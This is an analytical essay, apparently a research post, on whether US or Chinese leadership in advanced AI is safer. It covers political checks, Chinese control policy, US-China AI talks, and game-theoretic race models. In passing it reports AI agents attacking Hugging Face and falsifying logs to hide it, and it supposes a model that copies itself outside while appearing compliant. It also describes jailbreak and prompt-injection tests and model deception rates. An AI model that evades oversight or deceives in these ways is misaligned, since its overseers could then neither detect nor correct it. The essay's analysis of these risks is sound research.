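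If the companies stay private, their executives will make many of the decisions, and some of them answer to almost no one. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot remove him. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The staff could equally have used that influence against Altman, but they will lose it if AI does their work.

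One commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* found the politics of some company leaders encouraging. Altman has long supported a universal basic income, and Amodei has written at length about curing disease and helping poor countries. These are only statements of intention, and the commenter acknowledged that they might be posturing. A leader who had just acquired enormous power could change his mind, and nobody could hold him to his earlier statements.

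For now the three groups limit one another, as in the dispute over Claude. Much of the American advantage would disappear if one of them absorbed the others.

### How American checks have worked

The 2020 election is the best recent test of whether American leaders leave office. Donald Trump lost and tried to stay in power, but judges rejected nearly all of the more than 60 lawsuits he and his allies filed. Georgia's top election official, a Republican, refused to "find" him extra votes. Senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign together if he appointed an ally who would support his claims. A crowd attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but Vice President Mike Pence refused to block the count of electoral votes, and Joe Biden took office two weeks later.

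The checks worked in the 2020 election because particular people said no, including several whom Trump had chosen. If AI systems loyal to the president had been doing the work of the Justice Department and the state election offices, fewer people could have refused. The election is therefore good evidence about the United States as it was, but weaker evidence about a country that has automated its government.

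Some of the checks have also weakened since then. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for their official acts. Trump won that year's election, and on his first day back in office he granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the Capitol attack. Within days he also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate abuses inside federal agencies. The California court's finding that the government retaliated against Anthropic is another sign of this weakening, although a judge stopped that part of the government's action.

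Whistleblowers and the press have corrected some abuses that official oversight missed. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed through newspapers that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A secret court had been approving this for years. In 2015 an appeals court found that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended it that year. Snowden faces criminal charges and lives in Russia.

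Commenters in the forum discussion pointed to dissent within American AI companies. Employees left OpenAI over safety, and Google workers protested against Project Maven, a military AI programme. The commenters asked whether any Chinese company had seen similar dissent. Google let the Maven contract lapse, but in 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Another commenter thought the American advantage in openness was exaggerated, because the top laboratories in any country publish little.

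Elections let the United States change course, which may matter most if transformative AI takes a decade or more to arrive. One forum commenter noted that American policy can change a great deal every four years. But if the decisive period lasts only a year or two, it could fall within one presidency. Americans would then depend on whoever was in office, much as Chinese citizens depend on Xi. A president who planned to ignore the next election would also have a reason to act before it.

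### American power abroad

The late 1940s offer the most encouraging evidence of what the United States does with a large lead. It was the only country with nuclear weapons and had by far the largest economy. It occupied western Germany and Japan, helped both become democracies and let them grow into economic competitors. It also ignored calls like Russell's for an ultimatum to the Soviet Union. Its shortage of bombs may explain why it ignored those calls, but doesn't explain its restraint in Germany and Japan, where it could have kept control for much longer.

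Other countries have had worse experiences of American power. The United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. In 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that reportedly used Claude (Al Jazeera, cited in Adevărul). A war with Iran followed within weeks. Judged only by the use of force far from home, there is more reason to fear the United States than China.

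That comparison is a little unfair, because China had a weak navy for most of that time, and some of the leaders the United States attacked were dictators. But elections have restrained American foreign policy less than American government at home. Presidents of both parties have ordered military interventions, and the embargo on Cuba has lasted since 1962 through every change of government.

Sanctions are a quieter form of the same power, and they work well because so many banks need access to dollars. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed them on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court and on Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert who had accused Israel of genocide. Officials must now choose such targets a few at a time. AI that could read most of the world's public writing and financial records would make it easy to penalise thousands of critics. China already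 threatens its critics abroad, and the United States could do something similar through the banking system without sending threats.

### Citizens of neither country

Most people are neither American nor Chinese, and many of the protections in the American system are not meant for them. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited mass surveillance "of Americans". Amodei considers it illegitimate for a democracy to use surveillance and propaganda on its own people, but he accepts their use against autocracies and wants democracies to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". An Iranian who hates her government might welcome this, but she would have no vote on how far it went and could not easily challenge it in an American court.

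American institutions do give foreigners some protection. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in American courts, though some had already been there for six years. American reporters exposed the torture of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2004, and voters could hold it against the government. People in Xinjiang have nothing comparable, and neither would foreigners who fell under the CCP's control.

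Wealth may matter to them as much as liberty. A commenter in the forum discussion expected China to share the gains from AI more fairly, arguing that for 50 years American growth had mostly enriched the very wealthy while workers' wages stagnated. Another replied that Xi dislikes welfare, as his warnings against "welfarism" suggest, and that American voters who lost their jobs to machines could quickly force a change of policy. The reply is fairly convincing about American voters, who have protected Social Security, the public pension system, for decades and would have a strong motive to demand something similar if work disappeared. They would have much less reason to share the money with Nigeria or Bangladesh, and in 2025 the United States closed its main foreign aid agency. China lends heavily to poor countries but gives away comparatively little.

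World opinion does not clearly favour either country. According to Gallup, more people worldwide disapprove of each country's leadership than approve of it. Such polls measure opinions of current leaders and policies. Approval of the United States, for example, fell sharply when Trump first took office in 2017 and recovered under Biden. The polls are therefore a poor measure of how either country would behave with far more power. But they do suggest that people elsewhere would not willingly give either government control of the world, and that many might prefer the two countries to share power, so that each had to compete for their support.

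## Whether Chinese leaders would keep advanced AI under control

Amodei expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies try to prevent. Some people who fear loss of control expect the opposite, because the CCP's preoccupation with its own power, which makes it a dangerous ruler, might also make it careful in developing AI. The CCP jails people for organising a vigil, so it seems unlikely to tolerate an AI system that nobody controls.

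A China-led transition might bring more danger of tyranny but less danger of losing control of AI. However, a Communist Party that was good at controlling AI would also be better placed to rule forever. American executives want obedient AI too, so the claim that China would be less likely to lose control needs evidence that the party would sacrifice more speed for control than those executives would, and that its methods would work.

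### Shih's account of the party's brakes

In Patel's May 2025 podcast interview, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, political scientist Victor Shih of the University of California San Diego discussed a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang. Ding is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Chinese Communist Party's highest decision-making body. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih concluded that the party considers developing the brakes as important as developing AI. He said its leaders fear that someone abroad, or even inside the party, will use AI to usurp its power.

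Ding runs the party's science and technology commission and the office of its cybersecurity commission, which Xi heads. Shih expects AI to remain under the cybersecurity commission, because security matters most to the party. He also expects the party to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with the job of stopping it if necessary. He is "all but certain" that one person or a team at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its AI down. He infers this because every major Chinese internet company has such a team.

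When Patel asked what would make them do it, Shih gave the example of AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could contain it. That would be a failure of censorship, which is a different problem from misalignment. A misaligned system might give the approved answer to every political question while copying itself to outside computers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A censor who read only the agents' public output would not have noticed the attack.

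Shih also described a fear that AGI might "take off" and undermine the party's authority. This is closer to a fear of losing control of AI, but in his account a hostile person triggers the takeoff. The party seems to worry mainly about who is using AI, and much less about what AI might do without anyone misusing it.

The people Shih describes can shut down a service over banned videos, and they could do the same over a runaway agent if they learned of the problem in time. But they could not recall a model that a company had already released for download. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy outside the party's reach.

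### What Chinese officials have said and written

Xi has talked about controlling AI for years. At a Politburo study session in October 2018 he said that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". He repeated this at another session in April 2025 and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Shih takes these sessions seriously because he has spoken to people who lectured at them. The leaders know in advance what the lecturer will say, but the lecturer does not know what they will ask, and Xi's remarks afterwards become policy.

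However, "controllable" has two meanings in Chinese policy. At the April 2025 session Xi also asked for "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software, a standard phrase for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. A Chinese official who calls for controllable AI may therefore mean AI that American sanctions cannot disrupt.

In September 2024 a national standards committee published China's AI safety framework, which explicitly lists the risks of future systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and trying to seize control from humans. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Chinese officials therefore know about the danger much as Western researchers describe it. But the framework is only guidance, so companies can legally ignore it.

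China's binding AI rules deal mostly with harms other than loss of control. In July 2026, for example, rules took effect for humanlike AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. The rules show that Beijing will restrict a popular product to protect its users, but they do little to establish whether a powerful system would resist being shut down.

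### The dialogue with the United States

China and the United States held their first official AI dialogue under this arrangement during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

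Some proposals for later rounds directly concern loss of control. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. It proposed that the two countries agree on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, then decide which runaway or escaped models to report to each other, how quickly, and what should happen if either country failed to report. On the American side, Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents as a possible topic, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

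When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

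The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting did not mention any specific limit on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise in November 2024 that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the broader promise would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

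The incident channel also lacks important details. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a Chinese company could keep an accident from Beijing, which then could not warn Washington.

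Even a perfect channel between China and the United States would help only after something had gone wrong. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wants the two countries' next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a system. The governments scheduled their second round of AI talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

That report names He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade negotiations, as China's lead in the first round. Shih describes He as well known for starting an enormous property bubble in Tianjin, and names Ding as the official in charge of AI. Beijing may have chosen He only because the trade talks were a convenient place to start. But the choice gives some reason to suspect that China sees AI safety partly as something to bargain with.

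Beijing also gives up little by calling for control while it is behind the United States. If both countries slowed down, the leader would lose more, and the follower might catch up. China's statements would be more convincing if it kept making them after taking the lead, or if it had already made a real sacrifice for safety.

### Chips, jobs and DeepSeek

China has made some choices that hold back its AI developers and look like evidence of caution. After the US allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to Chinese buyers, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them, even though Chinese developers are short of computing power. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said access to restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. A government determined to win as quickly as possible would presumably have bought all the chips it could.

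The better explanation is that Beijing wants its own chip industry. According to TechRadar, Bessent gave this reason for the small number of H200 orders and added that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Buying American chips would speed up Chinese AI now, but it would take customers from Huawei and leave China open to a future ban. If Beijing expects the competition to last for decades, refusing the chips is a way to win it. Whatever the motive, this slows AI development in China, but only until Chinese factories can make good enough chips.

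Chinese authorities have also publicised court rulings that a company may not dismiss workers just because AI can do their jobs. These rulings make AI less profitable, because a company that must keep paying its staff saves less by automating their work. The government has a reason to support them, since mass unemployment could cause unrest. But an official who worries about unemployment may still be happy for a laboratory to train a much more powerful model, as long as companies introduce it gradually.

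The reaction to DeepSeek suggests that Chinese leaders may be less cautious. When its models became famous in early 2025, Chinese technology companies rushed to adopt them. Xi met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and other business leaders and, according to Patel, told them to accelerate technology. Shih agreed that the response was "very enthusiastic" and expects the state to invest heavily and help DeepSeek obtain chips. He sees no contradiction because he thinks the party wants both to develop AI and to have a way to stop it.

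The two aims conflict only when slowing AI development would set China back in its rivalry with the United States. Nobody has yet seen the party face that choice over the risk of losing control of AI. Its refusal of the H200 chips shows that it will accept delay for a strategic purpose, so it might accept delay for safety if its leaders were convinced of the danger.

### Safety tests of Chinese models

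Chinese laboratories publish much less about safety than the leading American ones. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, according to Anthropic, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A laboratory may run tests without publishing them, so this is weaker evidence about internal safety practices. But outsiders cannot check unpublished tests, and other laboratories cannot learn from them.

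In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with openly malicious requests, using a common "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's refusals. The model complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. An independent assessment published in April 2026 and cited by Anthropic similarly found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than leading American models did. Bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in the DeepSeek test, though both Anthropic and the American government have an interest in such findings.

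These tests measure how easily a model can be misused, and they provide little evidence about loss of control. A model that helps a criminal write a computer virus is doing what its user asked. Whether it helps or refuses does not show whether it would deceive its developers or resist being shut down.

Another CAISI test comes somewhat closer. CAISI planted instructions in material that AI agents would read during a task, to see whether the agents would follow those instructions instead of doing the task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to do so as those built on the American models. An agent that strangers can redirect so easily is not under its operator's control. But it is still obeying a human, so the test does not measure whether it has goals of its own.

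Results on misuse tests may also be an indirect sign of how much care a company takes. Preventing jailbreaks is tedious and brings in few customers, and a company that skips it may skip harder safety work too. It is riskier to infer from good results that a company is careful. An American company could train its models to refuse requests about weapons because customers and journalists check for that, and still know little about how the models would behave with more power.

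Censorship might create a risk specific to Chinese models. Researchers who audited DeepSeek found that politically sensitive facts often appeared in the model's internal reasoning but not in its final answer. Training that rewards a model for concealing what it has worked out could make it better at deceiving people about other things. The evidence so far does not support this. In LieCraft, a game with hidden roles, Claude 3.7 deceived other players better than GPT-4o did, and both were better at it than the Chinese models. In a more recent comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, 14.5 percent. The only American models compared, both from OpenAI, had rates of about 47 and 59 percent.

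Neither comparison included the strongest systems, and a game or questionnaire may not predict what a model does when it controls something important. But the comparisons are at least a reason not to assume that Chinese models are more misaligned because they are easier to misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that a growing number of researchers in Chinese laboratories worry about AI safety, but says this has not yet led to safety practices that match those in the United States.

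### Whether warnings would reach the top

Party leaders could want to keep advanced AI under control and still fail, because they depend on other people to tell them when something is wrong. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to Beijing. When patients with an unexplained pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the hospitals deferred to local health officials, who had reasons not to report the cases and kept them out of the system.

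The party's representative at an AI company could face the same temptation. If he stopped an important model and the danger turned out to be imaginary, he would have embarrassed the company and delayed a project that Xi cared about. If he said nothing, the problem might never be discovered. He has more reason to stop banned content, because the party has for decades punished people who let it through, and he knows what it looks like. He may not know how to recognise a misaligned model, which even specialists find difficult.

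Each additional layer of officials makes a warning less likely to reach China's leaders. If a warning has to pass through four people, and each passes on bad news 80 percent of the time, it has about a 41 percent chance of reaching the top. If each passes on bad news 95 percent of the time, the chance is about 81 percent. In a country with a free press, an employee who gets no response can go to a newspaper, so one timid manager is less likely to stop the warning. An employee who went to a newspaper in China would risk prison.

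Chinese leaders can be well informed about problems that are kept from the public. The Communist Party has long had journalists write confidential reports for officials on matters that newspapers may not cover. It could create a similar channel for AI engineers that rewards them for raising the alarm and doesn't punish honest mistakes. This would require few resources, and the party would have good reason to do it if it feared losing control of AI.

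Secrecy can also keep people from learning from accidents. In 1975 an accident at a reactor near Leningrad revealed a dangerous flaw in its design. The Soviet leadership had no wish to lose control of a reactor, but the authorities did not properly inform the operators of other reactors of that type, including those at Chernobyl, where one exploded in 1986. An AI laboratory that discovered a model deceiving its testers would help everyone by publishing the details, but a Chinese laboratory might need permission to publish, and officials might treat the discovery as a state secret.

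Chinese leaders can act forcefully once they accept that there is an emergency. On 23 January 2020 they sealed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million, to contain COVID-19, and they would probably be just as ready to switch off data centres. But in both cases much of the outcome depends on the weeks before the decision, when a capable AI system could do more than a virus to make itself hard to stop.

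### Competition inside China

A central authority strong enough to stop every company at once could in principle end racing within China. The Chinese Communist Party has already shown that it will hurt its own technology industry. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. The next year the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects and limited minors to about three hours of online games a week. Businesses collapsed, and their owners had little chance to object. An order to stop training AI systems above a certain size would face less resistance in China than in the United States, where companies could sue and lobby Congress.

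In ordinary times, however, central direction can make companies and provinces compete harder. When Beijing calls an industry strategic, state banks lend to companies that may never make a profit, and local governments borrow to invest in start-ups. Shih explains that the system rewards output whether or not anyone needs it, and the empty office towers of Tianjin are one result. China now has many AI developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, and local officials want successes to report, so neither the companies nor the officials gain much from being slower and more careful than their rivals.

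Centralisation also makes safety depend heavily on Xi's judgement. Members of the Standing Committee used to debate as rough equals and sometimes overruled the party leader. Xi has moved most decisions into small groups where almost everyone ranks below him, and Shih says that nobody in them would dare to disagree with him. Xi could have a system stopped the day he became convinced it was dangerous, but no court, legislature or rival official could stop it if he decided that the warnings were exaggerated.

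Xi would also have to weigh the danger of AI against the competition with the United States. Shih says that winning it is very important to Xi personally, and doubts that Xi understands all the technical details. The party's fear of losing power may therefore make it less cautious. AI that escapes control would threaten its rule, but so would a United States with a decisive strategic advantage, and Chinese leaders have thought about American power for much longer. They are most likely to slow AI development if they believe that the United States will not take advantage of the delay.

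## What formal models say about racing and accidents

Chinese and American leaders who fear the other country's power have a reason to hurry. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much danger such rivals would create for each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

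In their model, each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a winner that chose 0.7 runs a 30 percent risk of disaster.

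A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. A team can have high enmity in this sense simply because it has a lot to lose by coming second, even if it doesn't hate its rival.

Anyone who compares a Chinese-led future with a loss of control implicitly chooses a value for enmity, *e*. The earlier scale gives a free future 100 points and a permanent dictatorship 20, and a disaster can be set at 0. An American who is sure that a US lead would bring freedom and a Chinese lead dictatorship then has an enmity of 0.8. If he thinks either lead could end in dictatorship, and values a US lead at 92 points and a Chinese lead at 52, his enmity falls to about 0.43.

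### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by an amount *D*. The model measures this lead in units of safety, not months. A lead of 0.2 means the follower can draw level by choosing a safety level 0.2 lower than the leader's.

If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. The follower would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − *D*. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Overtaking is therefore the better choice when

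*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

While the leader's safety is above *D*/*e*, the follower gains by cutting its own, and the leader has to cut further to stay ahead. This stops when the leader reaches *s* = *D*/*e*. Neither team can then do better by changing its choice alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − *D*/*e*, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, which produces these risks:

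| Lead (*D*) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Across the middle row, the teams' skills and the technology stay the same. The risk rises from zero to 80 percent only because the teams mind losing more. Believing that a rival's victory would be catastrophic therefore makes a disaster more likely, even if the belief is true.

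The calculation uses only the follower's enmity, because the leader can always win with more safety than the follower could and so prefers to win whatever it thinks of the follower. If the United States leads and both countries know by how much, the risk depends on how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be. American fear of China matters if the United States falls behind, or if it doesn't know how far ahead it is.

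This gives the leader a selfish reason to reassure the follower. With a lead of 0.2, reducing the follower's enmity from 1 to 0.4 raises the leader's own chance of a successful victory from 20 to 50 percent. Aschenbrenner proposes offering Beijing non-interference and a share of the benefits, but only once American victory is certain. Such an offer might reduce Beijing's enmity, but in the model it reduces the danger only if Beijing believes it while the race is still on. Beijing might not believe it, because a country with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise.

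The formula can also be applied to Amodei's preference for widening the lead by restricting chips. A lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 give a 50 percent risk. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.3 and enmity stays the same, the risk falls to 25 percent. But if Beijing also concludes from the controls that the United States means to subdue it, and enmity rises to 0.8, the risk is about 63 percent. Jeffrey Ding warns in ChinAI that tighter controls would undermine cooperation with China on AI safety, though he says they might still be worth it.

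Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would describe a team that preferred disaster to a rival's victory. Eleanor Roosevelt's remark about Communism implies such a value. An enmity above 1 would not increase the risk in the two-team race, because a follower with an enmity of 1 already takes no precautions. Outside the model, though, a government that felt this way might start a war to stop a rival that was ahead.

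### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability but not their rivals', and teams that know neither. The second case is plausible because a laboratory may know exactly what staff and computers it has without knowing whether its approach will work.

The results depend on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and dropping precautions gains a team relatively little. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

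| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 2, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *μ* = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a team that knows its rival is close. When each team knows only its own capability, a team that cuts corners wins only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner cuts corners whenever the two best teams are close. As capability varies more widely, close races become less common, but cases where every team is weak become even less common, so public knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the first two rows. The United States and China are probably nearer to the public case, since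 companies advertise their test results and DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

Adding teams to the race increases the danger if no team knows any team's capability, or if every team knows all of them. When each team knows only its own capability, the effect depends on *μ*. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. At a *μ* of 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

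Ding quotes this finding to support his doubt that a large American lead would make AI safer, but the finding is about the number of teams racing, not the size of the lead. The same paper's result on lead size counts against his doubt, since under public information a larger lead always reduces the risk until the risk reaches zero. Later work supports his doubt better.

### Followers who gamble

The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over several rounds in which two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each round a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the most powerful version makes a state more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster.

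A follower that is hopelessly behind has little reason to risk an accident by using a crude AI system. But a follower that dreads losing to its rival will immediately use the crude system it already has if that gives it a fair chance of winning. If it caught up, it could compete just as well with a system it understood better. Under these conditions, a race with a clear leader is more dangerous than a close one, though the close race is more dangerous when enmity is moderate or the follower is weak.

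An American lead could therefore be risky if it left China frightened but still capable. Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months might be too large for China to gamble against, or it might be a size that makes gambling attractive. The model doesn't show which. Stafford and colleagues think that reducing enmity by building trust between the rivals may be better than having other countries help the follower catch up, because in their model greater enmity never makes a disaster less likely.

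They also found that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If using the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, both states can hold back for the time being. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both use it at every stage. An improvement from 21 to 16 percent could therefore increase the total danger by making that version just safe enough for both states to use. Further improvements reduce the danger, because both states are already using it.

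*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race at some sizes of lead but not at others.

### Luck, secrecy and careless rivals

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck through a quantity *m* that they call decisiveness. If one team's score is higher by *g*, its chance of winning is

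1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *g*)).

A team with a score advantage of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is 1 and 98 percent of the time if *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners does more to improve a team's chance of winning.

They find this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States spent heavily, worked in secret, and later carried out the first test although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States also entered the war in December 1941, so growing enmity could explain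 much of the change.

Luck also changes the effect of secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races openness helps, because a state that can see it is far behind may stop competing. The Soviet Union tried to produce this result by bluffing. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he gave no proof, and fear of a "missile gap" led the Americans to build more instead of giving up. In 1961 the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4.

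The original model also allows only the winner to cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser cause one too, and find that both teams then take less care, because each team's precautions do less to protect its own prize. This version fits AI better because a laboratory in second place could also have an accident like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

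The final case is a democracy racing an autocracy that minds disasters less. The democracy chooses less safety than it would against another democracy, because it has to keep up with a hastier rival. If Amodei is right that Chinese projects would be careless, American projects would become less careful too. The assumption that autocracies mind disasters less rests partly on research into how democracies limit casualties in war, which is weak evidence of how the CCP would treat a technology that threatened its own rule.

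### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The next month, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating under the same two beliefs that give a government reason to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage. The second is that rival governments understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions from them.

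The race could cause a war. If an American system could disarm China, Beijing would have good reason to attack the data centres before the system was finished. China might not attack if it did not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but it would need so much power, equipment and staff that China would probably notice. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no spare time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, because China can keep up if it can steal American models and has more reason to attack if it can't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

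Second, the race makes loss of control more likely and more harmful. A system that could overpower the world's armies would be extremely dangerous if it were misaligned. It would also have to improve very fast, or other countries would catch up before it gave the leading country a decisive advantage. Fast improvement leaves little time to test whether methods that controlled one system still work on a much stronger one.

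Third, winning could destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. Davidson and colleagues worry about this even without a race, but a race makes the risk worse because the work has to be quick and secret.

Katzke and Futerman believe that the three dangers turn the situation into a trust dilemma, in which each side races only if it expects the other to. Someone who accepts these dangers could still think that racing is unavoidable if they see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with the following payoffs.

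| A country's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. On these payoffs, even imperfect inspections would be enough if they convinced each country that the chance of the other keeping its word was above that threshold.

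The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning a race that the other side has not entered. If that payoff were 9, each country would need to be more than 50 percent sure of the other's restraint before holding back itself. If it were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each country would do better to race even if it were certain of the other's restraint. A government that was confident of controlling its AI and did not expect an attack might well see the game that way. The three dangers are reasons to think such a government would be mistaken, but it would still act on its own beliefs.

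Katzke and Futerman also show how a government that cares mainly about its own survival could decide to race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. The government considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it prefers the 10 percent risk. But if the 20 percent consisted entirely of Chinese domination, and the government thought domination only 0.4 times as bad as loss of control, holding back would be the better choice, because it would be equivalent to an 8 percent risk of losing control. An agreement that made China less likely to build superintelligence could also change the decision.

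The argument does not apply directly to people who want to race but do not expect a sudden decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman think that slower progress would let other countries keep up or intervene, so no one would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, people who expect slow progress have less to fear from China reaching superintelligence first, though China might still gain great wealth and influence.

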